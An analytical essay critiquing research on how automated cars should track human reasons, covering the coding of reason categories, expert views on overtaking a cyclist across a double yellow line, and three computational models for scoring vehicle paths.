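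The study's definitions don't settle this, however. They describe tactical reasons as motivations or intentions that guide short-term manoeuvres, and the wish to save time guides this overtaking manoeuvre. Two coders could both follow the definitions and still disagree, one calling the wish strategic because it is a goal for the whole trip and the other calling it tactical because it leads the car to overtake. This kind of overlap could lower the strategic score regardless of how common strategic reasons were.

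### The same words for reasons and behaviour

Much of the difficulty comes from using the words "normative", "strategic", "tactical" and "operational" for both reasons and the car's behaviour. The researchers sorted reasons and behaviour separately, but when discussing the results, Suryana describes using the framework to position reasons "across behavioural levels", which merges the two steps again.

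In the preprint, Suryana and colleagues give "minimising lane changes" as a typical tactical reason. A lane change is a manoeuvre, yet their table of behaviour lists "minimise manoeuvres" at the strategic level. Minimising lane changes is also something the car does, so under the study's rules it does not count as a reason. The reason would be the purpose this serves, such as safety or comfort.

The levels can be hard to tell apart even when the researchers are sorting only behaviour. In the journal version's safety row, Suryana and colleagues place early hazard signals at the tactical level and the early detection and signalling of sudden obstructions at the operational level. The same traffic psychologist contributed to both entries. A car that spots a fallen branch and warns the traffic behind it seems to fit both levels.

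The double meaning causes the most trouble for operational reasons, because the coders had to set aside the recommended behaviour and sort only its justification. For example, the statement that a car should brake to keep a safe distance looks operational because it mentions braking. But braking is the behaviour, so a coder following the procedure strictly would ignore it. The remaining reason is safety, which is no more operational than tactical or moral.

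The two explanations for the low operational score may therefore be connected. Operational reasons may be rare in the data because the method turns most of them into other kinds of reasons, and coders may disagree about the few that remain because it is unclear what an operational justification would look like.

The normative level has the opposite problem, since the label suits reasons better than behaviour. The table lists "equal treatment" and "reduce emissions" at this level, and both are standards for judging what the car does on every other level.

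### When the criteria disagree

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb and an automated car has half a second to start braking. At 50 km/h, it travels about seven metres in that time. The reason to brake is that the car should not hit people.

That reason is normative by the criterion of abstraction, because it applies to every person and every road, and by the criterion of human agent, because it comes from society at large. The timing criterion is less clear. The duty not to hit people is permanent, which also suggests a normative reason. But in the journal version, Suryana and colleagues describe the time scale as how close a reason is to influencing an action. This reason determines the action within half a second, so by that test it is operational.

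One solution is to identify two reasons, a normative one not to hit people and an operational one to brake now. This works for a philosopher laying out a chain of reasons, but it helps a coder less, because the expert may have made only one statement, and "brake now" is again a behaviour.

Some of the experts' answers are just as hard to place. The researchers put vigilance and readiness at the operational level, which should concern moment-to-moment control, but the expert who raised it was worried about how long periods of automation affect a driver's attention. Continuous control is also operational in their table, but they say it depends on design choices that keep the car monitoring its surroundings throughout the trip. In the preprint, Suryana and colleagues call it a design requirement. A coder thinking about the sensors at work would probably choose "operational", while one thinking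 about the engineers planning the system might well choose "strategic".

Some reasons fit categories at opposite ends of the scheme. The duty not to hit a pedestrian, for example, qualifies as both moral and operational. This overlap is more serious than an ordinary borderline case, in which a reason falls between neighbouring categories such as strategic and tactical.

### Whose reasons are operational?

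In principle, coders could settle such cases by identifying the human agent whose reason it is. This works only if different groups of people are associated with different categories, and the two versions of the study differ on how far that is true.

Suryana and colleagues find designers at every level in the preprint, but in the dissertation Suryana finds road users at every level. The table lists mostly the same agents in both versions, so the difference probably comes from ambiguity about whether an agent is the person who must provide a behaviour or the person it affects.

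Designers appear at all four levels, so knowing that a reason belongs to a designer doesn't help a coder choose between them. Knowing that it belongs to a lawmaker helps more, because the table names lawmakers only at the normative level. This may also help explain why the coders found moral reasons easier to recognise.

More strangely, the preprint by Suryana and colleagues lists the automated vehicle system itself, which has to monitor its surroundings, as one of two "relevant human agents" for continuous control. The other is the human driver, whom they include as a standard of how attentive the system should be.

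Neither the vehicle nor the driver fits the role. The tracking condition requires a vehicle to respond to human reasons, so counting the vehicle as one of the humans would let it pass by responding to itself. The driver is human, but in this passage the driver is a benchmark and need not be in the car or want anything from it. The preprint's table lists designers for the same entry. Listing the vehicle was probably a slip. Suryana and colleagues leave it out of the journal version, where they describe continuous control as making the car predictable and safe for other road users.

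The mistake is understandable, because it is unclear who has an operational reason when nobody is driving. The designer is the obvious candidate for the responsible human, but a designer's decision about braking is a general policy for thousands of cars. That policy is abstract and long-term, so the reason behind it doesn't seem to meet the other criteria for an operational reason.

A pedestrian in the car's path fits those criteria better. Someone about to be hit has an immediate and very specific reason to want the car to brake. This holds even if the pedestrian is looking at a phone, provided that reasons are facts that justify an action and not thoughts in somebody's head. But operational reasons would then belong to whoever is affected in the next half-second, whereas in the models of human driving that the category came from, they belonged to the person controlling the vehicle.

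Passengers are less likely to have operational reasons. Most have no view about how hard the car should brake, though one who feels sick might. A remote operator who could steer or brake the car would have operational reasons much as a driver does, but only while controlling it.

It is also possible that nobody has a separate operational reason when a car is driverless. The car would still act at the operational level, by steering and braking, but normative, strategic and tactical reasons would explain those actions. We would then not need to find a person whose operational reason explains each movement of the wheel. The scheme would need four categories for a car with a driver and perhaps only three for a car without one.

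### What the researchers reply

Suryana and colleagues discussed every disagreement until they reached full consensus. During these discussions, one co-author pointed out that some of the narrower groups of reasons could belong to more than one main category, depending on the context. They settled those cases by agreement too.

Discussion can improve coding, because a colleague can point out where a coder may have misread an answer or overlooked part of a definition. Researchers doing this kind of analysis often work by consensus for that reason.

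But consensus shows only that these researchers could agree after discussion, not whether another team would reach the same result from the same interviews. To find out, they could write down the rules they settled on and give them to new coders with a fresh set of reasons. If agreement on strategic and operational reasons then rose well above the original scores, the discussions would have produced clearer categories and not only a shared list.

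Suryana also accepts that some of the thirteen kinds of reason overlap, such as social appropriateness and acceptance, but argues that this does not affect the main findings about which reasons experts put first. Suryana recommends that later studies check the classification with quantitative methods or with other participants.

The argument is reasonable, because how experts rank safety against a passenger's schedule does not depend on whether coders label the schedule "strategic" or "tactical". But findings about priorities can't support the four categories, because the researchers could have reached those findings without using the categories.

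The reply also leaves out the findings that do depend on the categories. Suryana presents the links between institutions and normative reasons, and between people near the vehicle and the other reasons, as evidence for the proximity scale. This evidence depends on the reasons having been sorted correctly, including the strategic and operational ones, on which the coders at first agreed so little. The overlaps Suryana concedes are between kinds of reason, such as social appropriateness and acceptance, whereas the low kappas concern the main categories.

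### What a defender of the scale could reply

Someone who prefers the continuous proximity scale could regard the coders' disagreements as predictable, since people may draw the lines between categories in different places. People also disagree about whether a colour is blue or green, and this doesn't show that they see it differently. On this view, the fault is in the four categories, not in the underlying scale.

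This reply explains some of the disagreement well. Moral and strategic reasons are next to each other on the scale, and Suryana and colleagues give reasons that could be either as their example. A defender can also point out that the scale was meant only to show the relative positions of reasons.

Coders found the operational category much harder than the tactical one, which blurred borders alone can't explain. The operational category is at the end of the scale and borders only the tactical one, while the tactical category has a border on each side, so blurring should make the operational category easier to code. The rarity of operational reasons in the interviews might explain the difficulty, but that explanation doesn't depend on the scale being continuous.

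The published scores can't show whether the coders agreed about order, because each score records only whether coders applied a category. A coder who called a reason strategic when a colleague called it tactical counts as wrong on both categories, just as if the colleague had called it operational. Researchers could test the scale more directly by giving people pairs of reasons and asking which one is closer to the car's behaviour. If people mostly agreed on the order but disagreed on the labels, the defender would have a good case.

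Removing the boundaries between categories would not solve the problem of the pedestrian at the kerb. People might still disagree about whether the duty not to hit someone is closer to the car's behaviour than the passenger's wish to arrive on time. The duty is further away on the scale if judged by how general it is, but closer if judged by how soon the car has to act on it.

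## What the vehicle should do when reasons conflict

An automated car that cannot satisfy everyone's reasons at once needs a way to choose between them, even if researchers disagree about how to label them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio gave an example of one in 2020. It uses only the positions of reasons on the proximity scale and has two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
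2. Of the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

Suppose a driver wants to get home safely and also wants to change lanes now, but another car is in the blind spot. Changing lanes conflicts with getting home safely, the more distal reason, so rule 1 filters it out and the car stays in its lane. If the next lane is clear, the two reasons are compatible, and the car changes lanes because rule 2 favours the more proximal reason. "Get home safely" is too general to determine which lane to use, so rule 2 makes the algorithm practical by letting the driver choose when that choice fits the general plan.

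### Lucy and John

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrated the algorithm with stories about two neighbours driving home on the same winter night.

Lucy is wary of technology, so she drives manually through dense fog even though her car has an autopilot. The car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently around a wreck in her lane. It overrode her intention to keep going straight because that intention conflicted with her more distal plan to get home safely. The car had let her drive manually until then because no more distal reason ruled this out. If the law had banned manual driving as unsafe, the car would have prevented it under the same rules.

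John is going home on autopilot after working late when he reaches a crash. He knows he ought to stop and help but doesn't feel like it, so when the car starts to pull over, he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The car disconnects both, stops with its hazard lights on and calls the emergency services, while a recorded voice tells him to put on his safety vest and go to help. The obligation to help at a crash overrides John's intention to accelerate and his plan to go home because it is more distal than either.

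The algorithm treats these cases alike because it uses only distance. But Lucy's car overrules her for the sake of something she herself wants, while John's car overrules him for the sake of strangers. Many people who would welcome the swerve might object to a car that disables the controls and orders its driver out.

The algorithm would also stop John if he were driving an injured child to hospital, because getting the child there is still a plan and the obligation to help is still a norm. John could continue only if the law made an exception or a value more distal than the law favoured driving on. Saving lives might be such a value, but it also favours stopping for the people in the wreck.

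Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offered the algorithm as one policy among several. They said it seems to favour safety and society's rules over individual freedom, and that they were not necessarily campaigning for cars that make people stop at crashes.

### A cyclist and a double yellow line

Suryana and colleagues asked the 18 experts they interviewed about a more ordinary conflict. A passenger with an important meeting is commuting in an automated car. At its current speed, the car will reach the office on time in 20 minutes. It then catches up with a cyclist riding at half that speed, on a two-way road with a solid double yellow line that vehicles may not cross. No safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is currently empty.

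Each minute behind the cyclist would delay the passenger by half a minute. Two minutes behind the cyclist would hardly matter, but following the cyclist all the way would double the journey to 40 minutes. The description doesn't specify how far the cyclist is going or where the line ends, so the experts had to make their own assumptions about how much time the passenger would lose. *CARE Drive* has since used the same case to test AI models.

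At this stage the interviewer asked only for predictions and the reasons behind them. Some experts also said what the car *should* do, and Suryana and colleagues analysed those answers separately from the predictions.

### What the experts thought the car will do

Some experts predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist, because manufacturers program cars to obey traffic law or because overtaking could cause a collision. Others predicted that it would overtake, often because the passenger would not want to be late.

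The two groups disagreed less than this suggests. The article names six experts who predicted overtaking, and five of them expected a person to take the controls and overtake. One of the five, a software engineer, thought the driver would override the car because it would follow the rules strictly. Suryana and colleagues list this prediction under reasons why the car will overtake, although a human would be steering. Most of the named experts on both sides therefore seem to have expected the software to stay behind on its own.

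The exception was a safety consultant from the United Kingdom, who expected the car to overtake because British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. The cyclist in the scenario is riding at half the car's speed, so this rule would apply only if the car were travelling below 20 mph.

These answers also show that the experts imagined different cars. The description calls the person aboard a passenger, but the experts who predicted a takeover imagined someone who could drive. Those who assumed nobody could take over brought up other reasons, such as emissions and public acceptance.

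### What the experts thought it should do

Only one expert, the specialist in law, said the car should stay behind the cyclist, arguing that manufacturers already program cars to follow traffic rules and should continue to do so.

Six experts named in the article thought the car should overtake, even if that meant crossing the double yellow line. Some worried that having a car close behind might stress the cyclist, and others that a queue behind the slow car could cause frustration and new risks. A safety consultant from the United States added that holding up traffic would increase emissions. One researcher thought that following for a long time would tire the driver, and would have taken control to overtake.

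The six-to-one majority is weaker evidence than it looks, because no question asked for a recommendation and most of the experts apparently didn't make one. Experts who thought the car would do something foolish may have been the most likely to volunteer an opinion.

Earlier in the interviews, four experts had treated obeying traffic law as a strict moral baseline, but two of them wanted the car to cross the line. They may have changed their minds once they pictured an empty lane and a slow bicycle, or they may have meant all along that a baseline allows exceptions.

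Suryana and colleagues found that safety was the one consideration the experts would not give up. Experts who accepted overtaking typically required that the opposite lane be clear or that the car leave the cyclist enough room. But the experts still disagreed about what safety required. A motion-planning researcher cited it as a reason to stay behind the cyclist, because overtaking is risky, while the American consultant cited it as a reason to overtake, because disrupted traffic is also risky.

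### Ranking the cyclist, the policymaker and the passenger

The interviewer then described what three people wanted and asked whose intentions should matter most. Seventeen experts gave a ranking.

| Person and intention | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist: to keep a safe distance from the car | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Road policymaker: to have both stay in their lanes, for everyone's safety | 5 | 5 | 7 |
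| Passenger: to pass the cyclist and reach the office on time | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Experts who put the cyclist first mostly said that cyclists have no protection in a crash and that there is a moral duty to minimise harm. They considered the passenger safe inside the car and thought being on time mattered less than someone else's safety. One also mentioned Vision Zero, the policy of aiming for no deaths or serious injuries on the road.

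Five experts put the policymaker first, but the text names only three of them. Two saw policymakers as legitimate representatives of the public, responsible for building safety into roads and rules. The third, the legal specialist, thought policymakers' priorities should reflect the protection of vulnerable people, so putting the policymaker first also indirectly protected the cyclist. We can't reliably identify the other two because the names in the text don't quite match the totals in the table.

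Suryana and colleagues conclude that the safety of vulnerable people came first, the safety of the whole traffic system second and individual convenience last. The cyclist's position is clear. The order of the other two is much less so, as the complete rankings show. Only one combination fits the totals:

- Seven experts ranked the cyclist first, the passenger second and the policymaker third.
- Five ranked the cyclist first, the policymaker second and the passenger third.
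- Five ranked the policymaker first, the cyclist second and the passenger third.

The most common ranking therefore put the passenger's punctuality above the policymaker's rule. Overall, though, slightly more experts ranked the policymaker above the passenger, by ten to seven.

The wording of the ranking made it unlikely that anyone would put the passenger first, because it gave the cyclist and the policymaker an interest in safety and the passenger only an interest in being on time. A real passenger would also want to avoid a head-on collision. The ranking also left out the drivers stuck behind the car and anyone who might come the other way, although several experts had mentioned the traffic when explaining why the car should overtake.

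### The expert who refused to rank

One expert, who works on technical validation and travel behaviour, declined to rank the three people. The expert argued that legal and safety obligations should determine what the car does, and that weighing people's preferences against each other was inappropriate.

The study defines reasons as justifications, and the objection fits that definition better than the question did. Suryana and colleagues asked about "intentions" because they thought participants would find the word clearer. A policymaker's wish that cars stay in their lanes gives the car a reason to do so because the wish is part of a valid law, but a mere dislike of seeing cars overtake would not give it a reason to stay behind.

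Replacing intentions with obligations would make the passenger's case much weaker, since nobody is obliged to break the law to get the passenger to a meeting. But some conflicts would remain. If obeying the line put the cyclist in danger, the car would still need some way to decide between its obligation to obey the law and its obligation to protect the cyclist.

### From a ranking to a manoeuvre

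A ranking of people doesn't directly determine what the car should do. Later in the questionnaire, which Suryana and colleagues include in their 2025 preprint, the experts saw three possible manoeuvres, each of which leaves out one person's intention:

- Staying behind the cyclist leaves out the passenger.
- Squeezing past within the lane leaves out the cyclist.
- Overtaking in the opposite lane leaves out the policymaker.

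If each expert had chosen the manoeuvre that satisfied the two people they ranked highest, ten would have kept the car behind the cyclist, seven would have had it use the opposite lane, and none would have had it squeeze past. The interviewer also asked the experts to rank the manoeuvres themselves, but the journal version does not report their answers, so these counts are only an inference from how they ranked the people.

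On this reading, the rankings favour staying behind by ten to seven, but the recommendations that experts volunteered favoured overtaking by six to one. Part of the difference may arise because the ranking left out some people, such as the drivers behind the car. An expert who wanted the car to overtake so that those drivers could keep moving could not express that by ranking the passenger higher or lower.

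### Whether the answers match the algorithm

In both versions of the study, Suryana and colleagues write that how experts balanced reasons "echoes" the model in which a car responds to the most proximal reasons unless more distal values override them. One way to test this is to apply the two rules to the cyclist case.

Overtaking is a tactical intention, arriving on time is a strategic plan, and the ban on crossing the line is a legal norm, which makes it the most distal of the three. The intention to overtake conflicts with the ban, so rule 1 filters it out. It also filters out the plan to arrive on time if overtaking is the only way to achieve it. The ban remains, so the car stays behind the cyclist. The legal specialist recommended this, while six experts wanted the car to overtake.

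The algorithm can let the car overtake only if some reason for overtaking is more distal than the ban. Avoiding harm is the best candidate, since it is more general than any traffic rule and is the purpose of this one. If staying behind endangered the cyclist more than overtaking would, the duty to avoid harm would override the ban and the car would cross the line. On a literal reading of rule 1, it would do so only for the cyclist's sake, because the passenger's plan would still conflict with the ban.

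The scenario doesn't clearly support that assumption. If the cyclist is nervous about a car close behind, the car can drop back, which protects the cyclist and obeys the law. Overtaking means entering the opposite lane on a road with no safe passing zone in sight. The remaining safety argument for overtaking depends on indirect risks, such as an impatient driver further back trying something dangerous. Avoiding harm is therefore a reason both for overtaking and for staying behind. Deciding which option it favours requires an estimate of the risks, which can't be derived from its position on the scale.

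The four categories don't resolve this conflict either, because obeying the law and avoiding harm are both moral reasons. If the algorithm used the categories instead of the continuous scale, neither reason would be more distal, so rule 1 would remove neither and rule 2 would not determine which to follow. The same would happen with the American consultant's concern about emissions, which the study also places at the normative level.

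The continuous scale could break the tie by placing avoiding harm as more distal than obeying traffic law. But someone would first have to judge that avoiding harm is more distal. If they base that judgment on a belief that avoiding harm is more important, the algorithm's ranking only reflects that belief.

The experts' rankings fit the algorithm no better if we go by how distal each person is. Policymakers are the most distal, yet 12 of 17 experts put the cyclist first. The cyclist's wish for a safe distance could reasonably be treated as an instance of the duty to avoid harm, which is very distal. But that doesn't explain why seven experts put the passenger above the policymaker. They preferred a plan to a norm, and the algorithm never lets a plan override a conflicting norm.

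Suryana and colleagues add that experts weighed reasons differently depending on the situation, and that this makes it hard to build a fixed hierarchy into a car. The two-rule algorithm is a fixed hierarchy, and the experts' answers resemble it only loosely, because they often let general values such as safety override a more immediate wish to save time.

### Three guidelines and how they changed

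Suryana and colleagues derived three guidelines for cases like this one from the experts' answers, then changed the guidelines substantially between the preprint and the journal version. The table lists both sets by topic.

| Topic | 2025 preprint | 2026 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Always put safety first. | Always put the safety of the most vulnerable road users above the interests of better-protected people, such as passengers. |
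| Traffic law | Obey it by default. Limited exceptions may be justified when obeying it contradicts higher-priority values. | Obey it by default. Limited exceptions may be justified when obeying it would endanger vulnerable people or go against collective interests, provided that safety can be fully maintained. |
| Purpose of exceptions | Take the pragmatic action when strict obedience gets in the way of values such as comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, provided that safety is fully maintained. | Serve the greater public good, not just the convenience of the car's occupants. |

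Under the 2025 guidelines, efficiency was a legitimate reason to depart from a traffic rule, so a car could arguably have crossed the line just to save its late passenger time. Under the 2026 guidelines, the passenger's convenience is not enough reason to cross it. The rankings probably influenced this change, because Suryana and colleagues had not analysed them in the preprint, and no expert ranked the passenger first. Suryana keeps the 2026 version in the dissertation.

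The new limit may be easy to get around. The collective interests in the 2026 version include avoiding discomfort and confusion, and almost any overtaking makes someone further back more comfortable. A carmaker that wanted to please its customers could describe most of their time savings as smoother traffic for everybody.

Crossing into the opposite lane always adds some risk, so if we read the condition that safety be "fully maintained" strictly, the car could almost never cross. On a looser reading, the risk need only be acceptably small, but then someone has to decide how small. One of the experts had pointed out earlier in the interviews that a car whose priority was zero risk might never move.

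The guideline on safety also goes further than the experts' answers. They ranked the cyclist's safety above the passenger's punctuality, but the guideline ranks it above the passenger's *interests*, which presumably include survival. Suppose a lorry appears while the car is halfway past the cyclist, and the car can avoid a head-on collision only by moving dangerously close to the bicycle. Taken literally, the guideline requires the car to protect the cyclist at the passenger's expense. Some people would defend that choice, but the experts were asked about a late commuter, so their answers can't show that they would.

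Suryana and colleagues first offered their guidelines as a framework for ethically ambiguous everyday driving in general, but the later journal version bases its principle on the cyclist case and leaves its use elsewhere to be tested. Suryana also notes that nobody has yet built this order of priorities into the computer models that score possible paths for a car.

### The case for obeying the line

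Only the legal specialist recommended that the car stay behind the cyclist, but the argument for doing so is stronger than that limited support suggests. A driver who crosses the line on an empty road makes one exception and can be held to account for it, but a manufacturer that programs cars to do the same makes the exception on every road with such a line, which in effect changes the law.

The line may also reflect facts that the car can't detect. Road engineers may have painted it because of a dip that hides oncoming traffic, or a farm entrance just beyond the bend. An opposite lane that is "currently empty" may not stay empty long enough for the car to overtake. People coming the other way also rely on the line, and the experts who put the policymaker first valued the predictability of everyone following the same rules.

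Strict obedience to the law has a weakness in cars that people can take over. Five experts predicted that a frustrated driver would grab the wheel and overtake anyway. The cyclist would then depend on the judgement of an impatient person who had only just taken control, which might be more dangerous than letting the software overtake with plenty of room. This objection doesn't apply to a driverless car whose passenger has no controls, although other drivers in the queue might still lose patience.

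The British exception for slow cyclists offers a way to resolve the conflict. A legislature could specify how slow the cyclist must be, how far ahead the road must be clear and how much room the car must leave. A car that overtook under those conditions would obey the law and protect the cyclist, and it might also get the passenger there on time. Suryana and colleagues similarly recommend that policymakers consider letting automated vehicles depart from strict rules within regulated limits.

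Where the law makes no such exception, dropping back and staying behind the cyclist seems the better default. This gives the cyclist room, though it delays the passenger by 30 seconds for every minute spent following. It also leaves the decision about when cars may cross the line to people with the authority to make it. If the delay makes the queue behind dangerous, the car could pull over where there is space and let the other drivers past.

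## Computer models that turn reasons into driving behaviour

A car's planning software chooses between paths by comparing numbers, so a reason such as keeping a cyclist safe can affect the choice only if someone expresses it as a number. Researchers have published three models that attempt this and tested all three on a simulated car stuck behind a slow cyclist.

### The 2020 control model

Calvert and Mecacci first listed what a control system for city traffic has to cover: roads and signals, the vehicle's sensors and controls, and the driver's state, perception and decisions. They then divided tracking into agents, from the driver to society, and reasons, from proximal to distal. They divided tracing into knowledge, capacity and moral awareness.

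Only a few of these parts appear in the equations. Calvert and Mecacci left out laws, norms and values because of their "immense complexity", and simply assumed that drivers and designers were aware of their roles. The simulated Level 4 car responds to two reasons, safety and a short trip:

- control = tracking + tracing
- tracking = *S* + *T*
- tracing = *K* × *C*

*S* is the safety score, which rises with the car's distance from the cyclist and from the centre line, and falls with speed. *T* is the time score, which falls the longer the car takes to pass and the further its speed is from the desired speed. *K* is knowledge, which grows with every cyclist the car meets. *C* is capacity, which depends on how many of its earlier overtaking attempts went badly. The car overtakes when

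2 × *K* × *C* × *S* > *T*

The 2 has no physical meaning and only balances the two sides. Suppose the safety score is 0.5. For an inexperienced car with *K* = 0.4 and *C* = 1, the left side is 0.4, so the car waits until the time score drops below 0.4. For a more experienced car with *K* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.9, the left side is 0.81, so it overtakes much sooner through the same gap.

The longer the car waits, the lower its time score falls and the less safety it needs before it overtakes. An impatient driver behaves roughly this way, but the rule is odd for a model of responsible control. In the two-rule algorithm that Mecacci had published with Santoni de Sio, a plan to arrive sooner could never override a conflicting norm.

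Calvert and Mecacci simulated 200 encounters of up to 60 seconds each. The cyclist rode at 4 metres per second and swayed from side to side, partly at random, while the car's preferred speed was 12 metres per second. The car's decision to overtake was not reassessed once it had begun, and the cyclist sometimes moved into its path. The model recorded this as a "bad experience" and made the car leave slightly more room in future encounters. On a real street, the two would have collided unless the car reacted. Bad experiences became rarer over the 200 encounters, and the overall control score rose.

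Part of that rise is built into the equations. Knowledge increases after every encounter, including the bad ones, which raises the score whether or not the car has learned anything useful. The printed safety formula also can't be exactly the one they ran. It takes logarithms of distance divided by speed, and at 12 metres per second, with only about a metre on either side, both logarithms are negative, so the safety score would always be zero and the car would never overtake.

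Adding tracking to tracing is questionable too, because a high score for one can make up for a low score for the other, whereas the theory requires both. Calvert and Mecacci multiplied knowledge by capacity because they considered each useless without the other, and the same argument seems to apply to tracking and tracing. They called the choice to add arbitrary, along with many of their other formulas. They wanted to demonstrate a mechanism, and they thought such scores made most sense for comparisons, such as whether control had increased since an earlier moment.

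This model uses two of the four categories as labels. Calvert and Mecacci call safety a tactical reason and a short trip a strategic one, and they assume that the car satisfies all operational reasons. Yet they describe the safety reason as a "general human moral intention" not to cause an accident or make people feel unsafe, which would make it a moral reason under the later definitions. The labels also have no effect on the car, because the equations include neither the labels nor a reason's position on the proximity scale.

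### A supervisor that watches three scores

The second model, presented in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), is built around three people, or "stakeholders", rather than the labels. It gives each a score between 0 and 1 for how well the car's behaviour suits them.

| Person | Reason | What lowers the score |
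|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Rule compliance | Any distance over the centre line |
| Cyclist | Safety and comfort | A car closer than 8 metres, or one that has spent more than 5 seconds that close |
| Driver | Efficiency | More than 10 seconds spent within 12 metres of the cyclist |

Beyond each limit, the score falls exponentially:

score = e^(−0.2 × excess)

Here e is about 2.718, and the excess is the number of metres or seconds past the limit. The cyclist has one score for distance and another for time, and the model multiplies them. If a car has followed 6 metres behind for 8 seconds, the distance score is 0.67 and the time score 0.55, so the cyclist's overall score is 0.37. (The conference paper prints the distance formula with a sign reversed, which would give scores above 1. The version in the later scoring study is correct.)

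The supervisor calculates all three scores at every time step. If any score drops below 0.7, it treats the car as misaligned with that person's reason and requests a new path.

The underlying software comes from Rahmani, Calvert and van Arem (2025), in *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions*. It has two layers. A planner searches for the path to the destination with the lowest total penalty, where length, hard steering and closeness to obstacles all add to the penalty. A controller then follows that path using model predictive control. It predicts where different sequences of steering and acceleration would take the car, and picks the one with the lowest penalty for straying from the path and for abrupt changes in steering or acceleration. It carries out only the first step of that sequence, then measures the car's position and repeats the process.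 Rahmani and colleagues set the controller to predict 13 steps ahead, each a tenth of a second long.

The supervisor acts on the planner, not the controller. The planner normally treats areas that traffic rules prohibit much like obstacles, by giving them a very high penalty. When the supervisor triggers a search for a new path, the planner can temporarily lower that penalty and search the opposite lane as well.

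Suryana and colleagues ran the simulation with and without the supervisor. Without it, the car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing and speeding up, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The policymaker's score stayed at 1, the cyclist's fluctuated and declined, and the driver's dropped almost to zero. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, close to the 11.8 seconds of following implied by the formula. The car then overtook using the opposite lane and reached its goal after 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dipped as it overtook, and all three scores returned to 1 afterwards.

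The runs show that engineers can add such a check to an existing planner and controller without rebuilding either. They are much weaker evidence that the car made a good decision. The supervisor detected only a low score, and the car crossed the line because the engineers had decided that the planner should respond by relaxing the traffic rule. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger does not resolve conflicts between values, and they leave the choice between alternatives to later work.

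The formulas favour a different response. If the car drops back to 13 metres behind the cyclist, it is in its own lane, more than 8 metres from the cyclist and more than 12 metres away by the driver's measure. All three scores are then 1, the maximum, and they stay there however long the car follows the cyclist. The driver's score is meant to represent efficiency, but it measures how long the car has been close to the cyclist rather than how late the driver will be.

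The threshold of 0.7 is also much stricter for some people's scores than for others'. Assuming the model measures the distance over the centre line in metres, the policymaker's score stays above 0.7 until the car is almost 1.8 metres over. A car driving exactly down the middle of an opposite lane 3.5 metres wide would still meet the threshold. The cyclist's score drops below 0.7 whenever the car is within about 6.2 metres, and hardly any road has room to overtake at that distance. In their formal statement of the problem, Suryana and colleagues require every score to stay at or above its threshold. Taken literally, that rules out practically every overtaking manoeuvre, including the one in their simulation.

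It also matters whose score triggered the replanning. A driver's impatience was enough to make the car cross a line it was legally forbidden to cross, but Suryana's later guidelines rule out exceptions made only for an occupant's convenience.

The supervisor's calculations don't use the four categories, but the software has a similar division. Rahmani and colleagues compare their two layers with Michon's model of driving: the planner does the strategic and tactical work, and the controller does the operational work. As in the SAE standard, these levels classify functions, not reasons. The controller does account for one reason, passenger comfort, by penalising abrupt changes. An engineer chose the size of that penalty, and the supervisor's three scores don't include it.

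### Scoring every candidate path

The supervisor leaves open which new path to take. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, address this by scoring several candidate paths, and Suryana includes a revised version as chapter 4 of the dissertation. The method has six steps:

1. At each moment along a path, score how well the car satisfies each reason, from 0 to 1.
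2. Average those scores over the whole path. Call the result *F*.
3. For each person, multiply each *F* by a weight *α* for how much that reason matters to them, and add the results. Each person's *α* weights add up to 1.
4. Multiply each person's total by a weight *w* for how much that person counts, and add the results. The *w* weights also add up to 1.
5. Multiply by a balance factor *B*.
6. Choose the path with the highest score.

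The score is *B* × Σ *w* × (Σ *α* × *F*), where the inner sum runs over one person's reasons and the outer sum over all the people.

The balance factor is there to discourage designers from ignoring anyone. It compares the actual weights with an ideal set, typically equal weights:

*B* = (1 − *D*) × *M*

*D* is the root-mean-square difference between the actual and ideal weights, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared ideal weights. *M* is the smallest ratio of any person's actual weight to their ideal weight. *B* is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any person's weight is zero.

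Suryana and colleagues based their test on a video of a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, about walking pace, on a road with a 30 km/h limit, two 3.5-metre lanes and no oncoming traffic. The policymaker, driver and cyclist each have one reason, scored much as in the supervision study. The four candidate paths are staying behind the cyclist and overtaking with a small, medium or large gap.

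With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured overtaking with the large gap, and giving the policymaker enough weight favoured staying behind. Suryana and colleagues point out that small changes in the weights could suddenly change which option scores highest.

### A worked example

An invented example shows why a close pass can get the best score. Each path lasts 20 seconds, and the software scores it once a second, using the limits from the supervision study and timers that start at zero. The cyclist rides 1.5 metres to the right of the centre line. Passing takes four seconds, and for the other 16 the car is too far away to affect anyone's score.

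In the close pass, the car is 2 metres from the cyclist and half a metre over the line. During those four seconds the cyclist's score is 0.30, so the average over the path is (16 × 1 + 4 × 0.30) ÷ 20 = 0.86. In the wide pass, the car is 4 metres from the cyclist and 2.5 metres over the line. The last two rows compare following distances of 6 and 13 metres.

| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Equal weights | Cyclist 0.6, others 0.2 |
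|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Wide pass | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Follow at 6 metres | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Follow at 13 metres | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two columns show the weighted totals before the balance factor is applied. Without the bottom row, equal weights give the same order as the published result, with the close pass first and following last. The wide pass scores higher than the close pass only when the cyclist's weight is about twice the policymaker's. If the driver and cyclist have equal weights, following at 6 metres scores higher than the close pass only when the policymaker's weight is more than 95% of the total.

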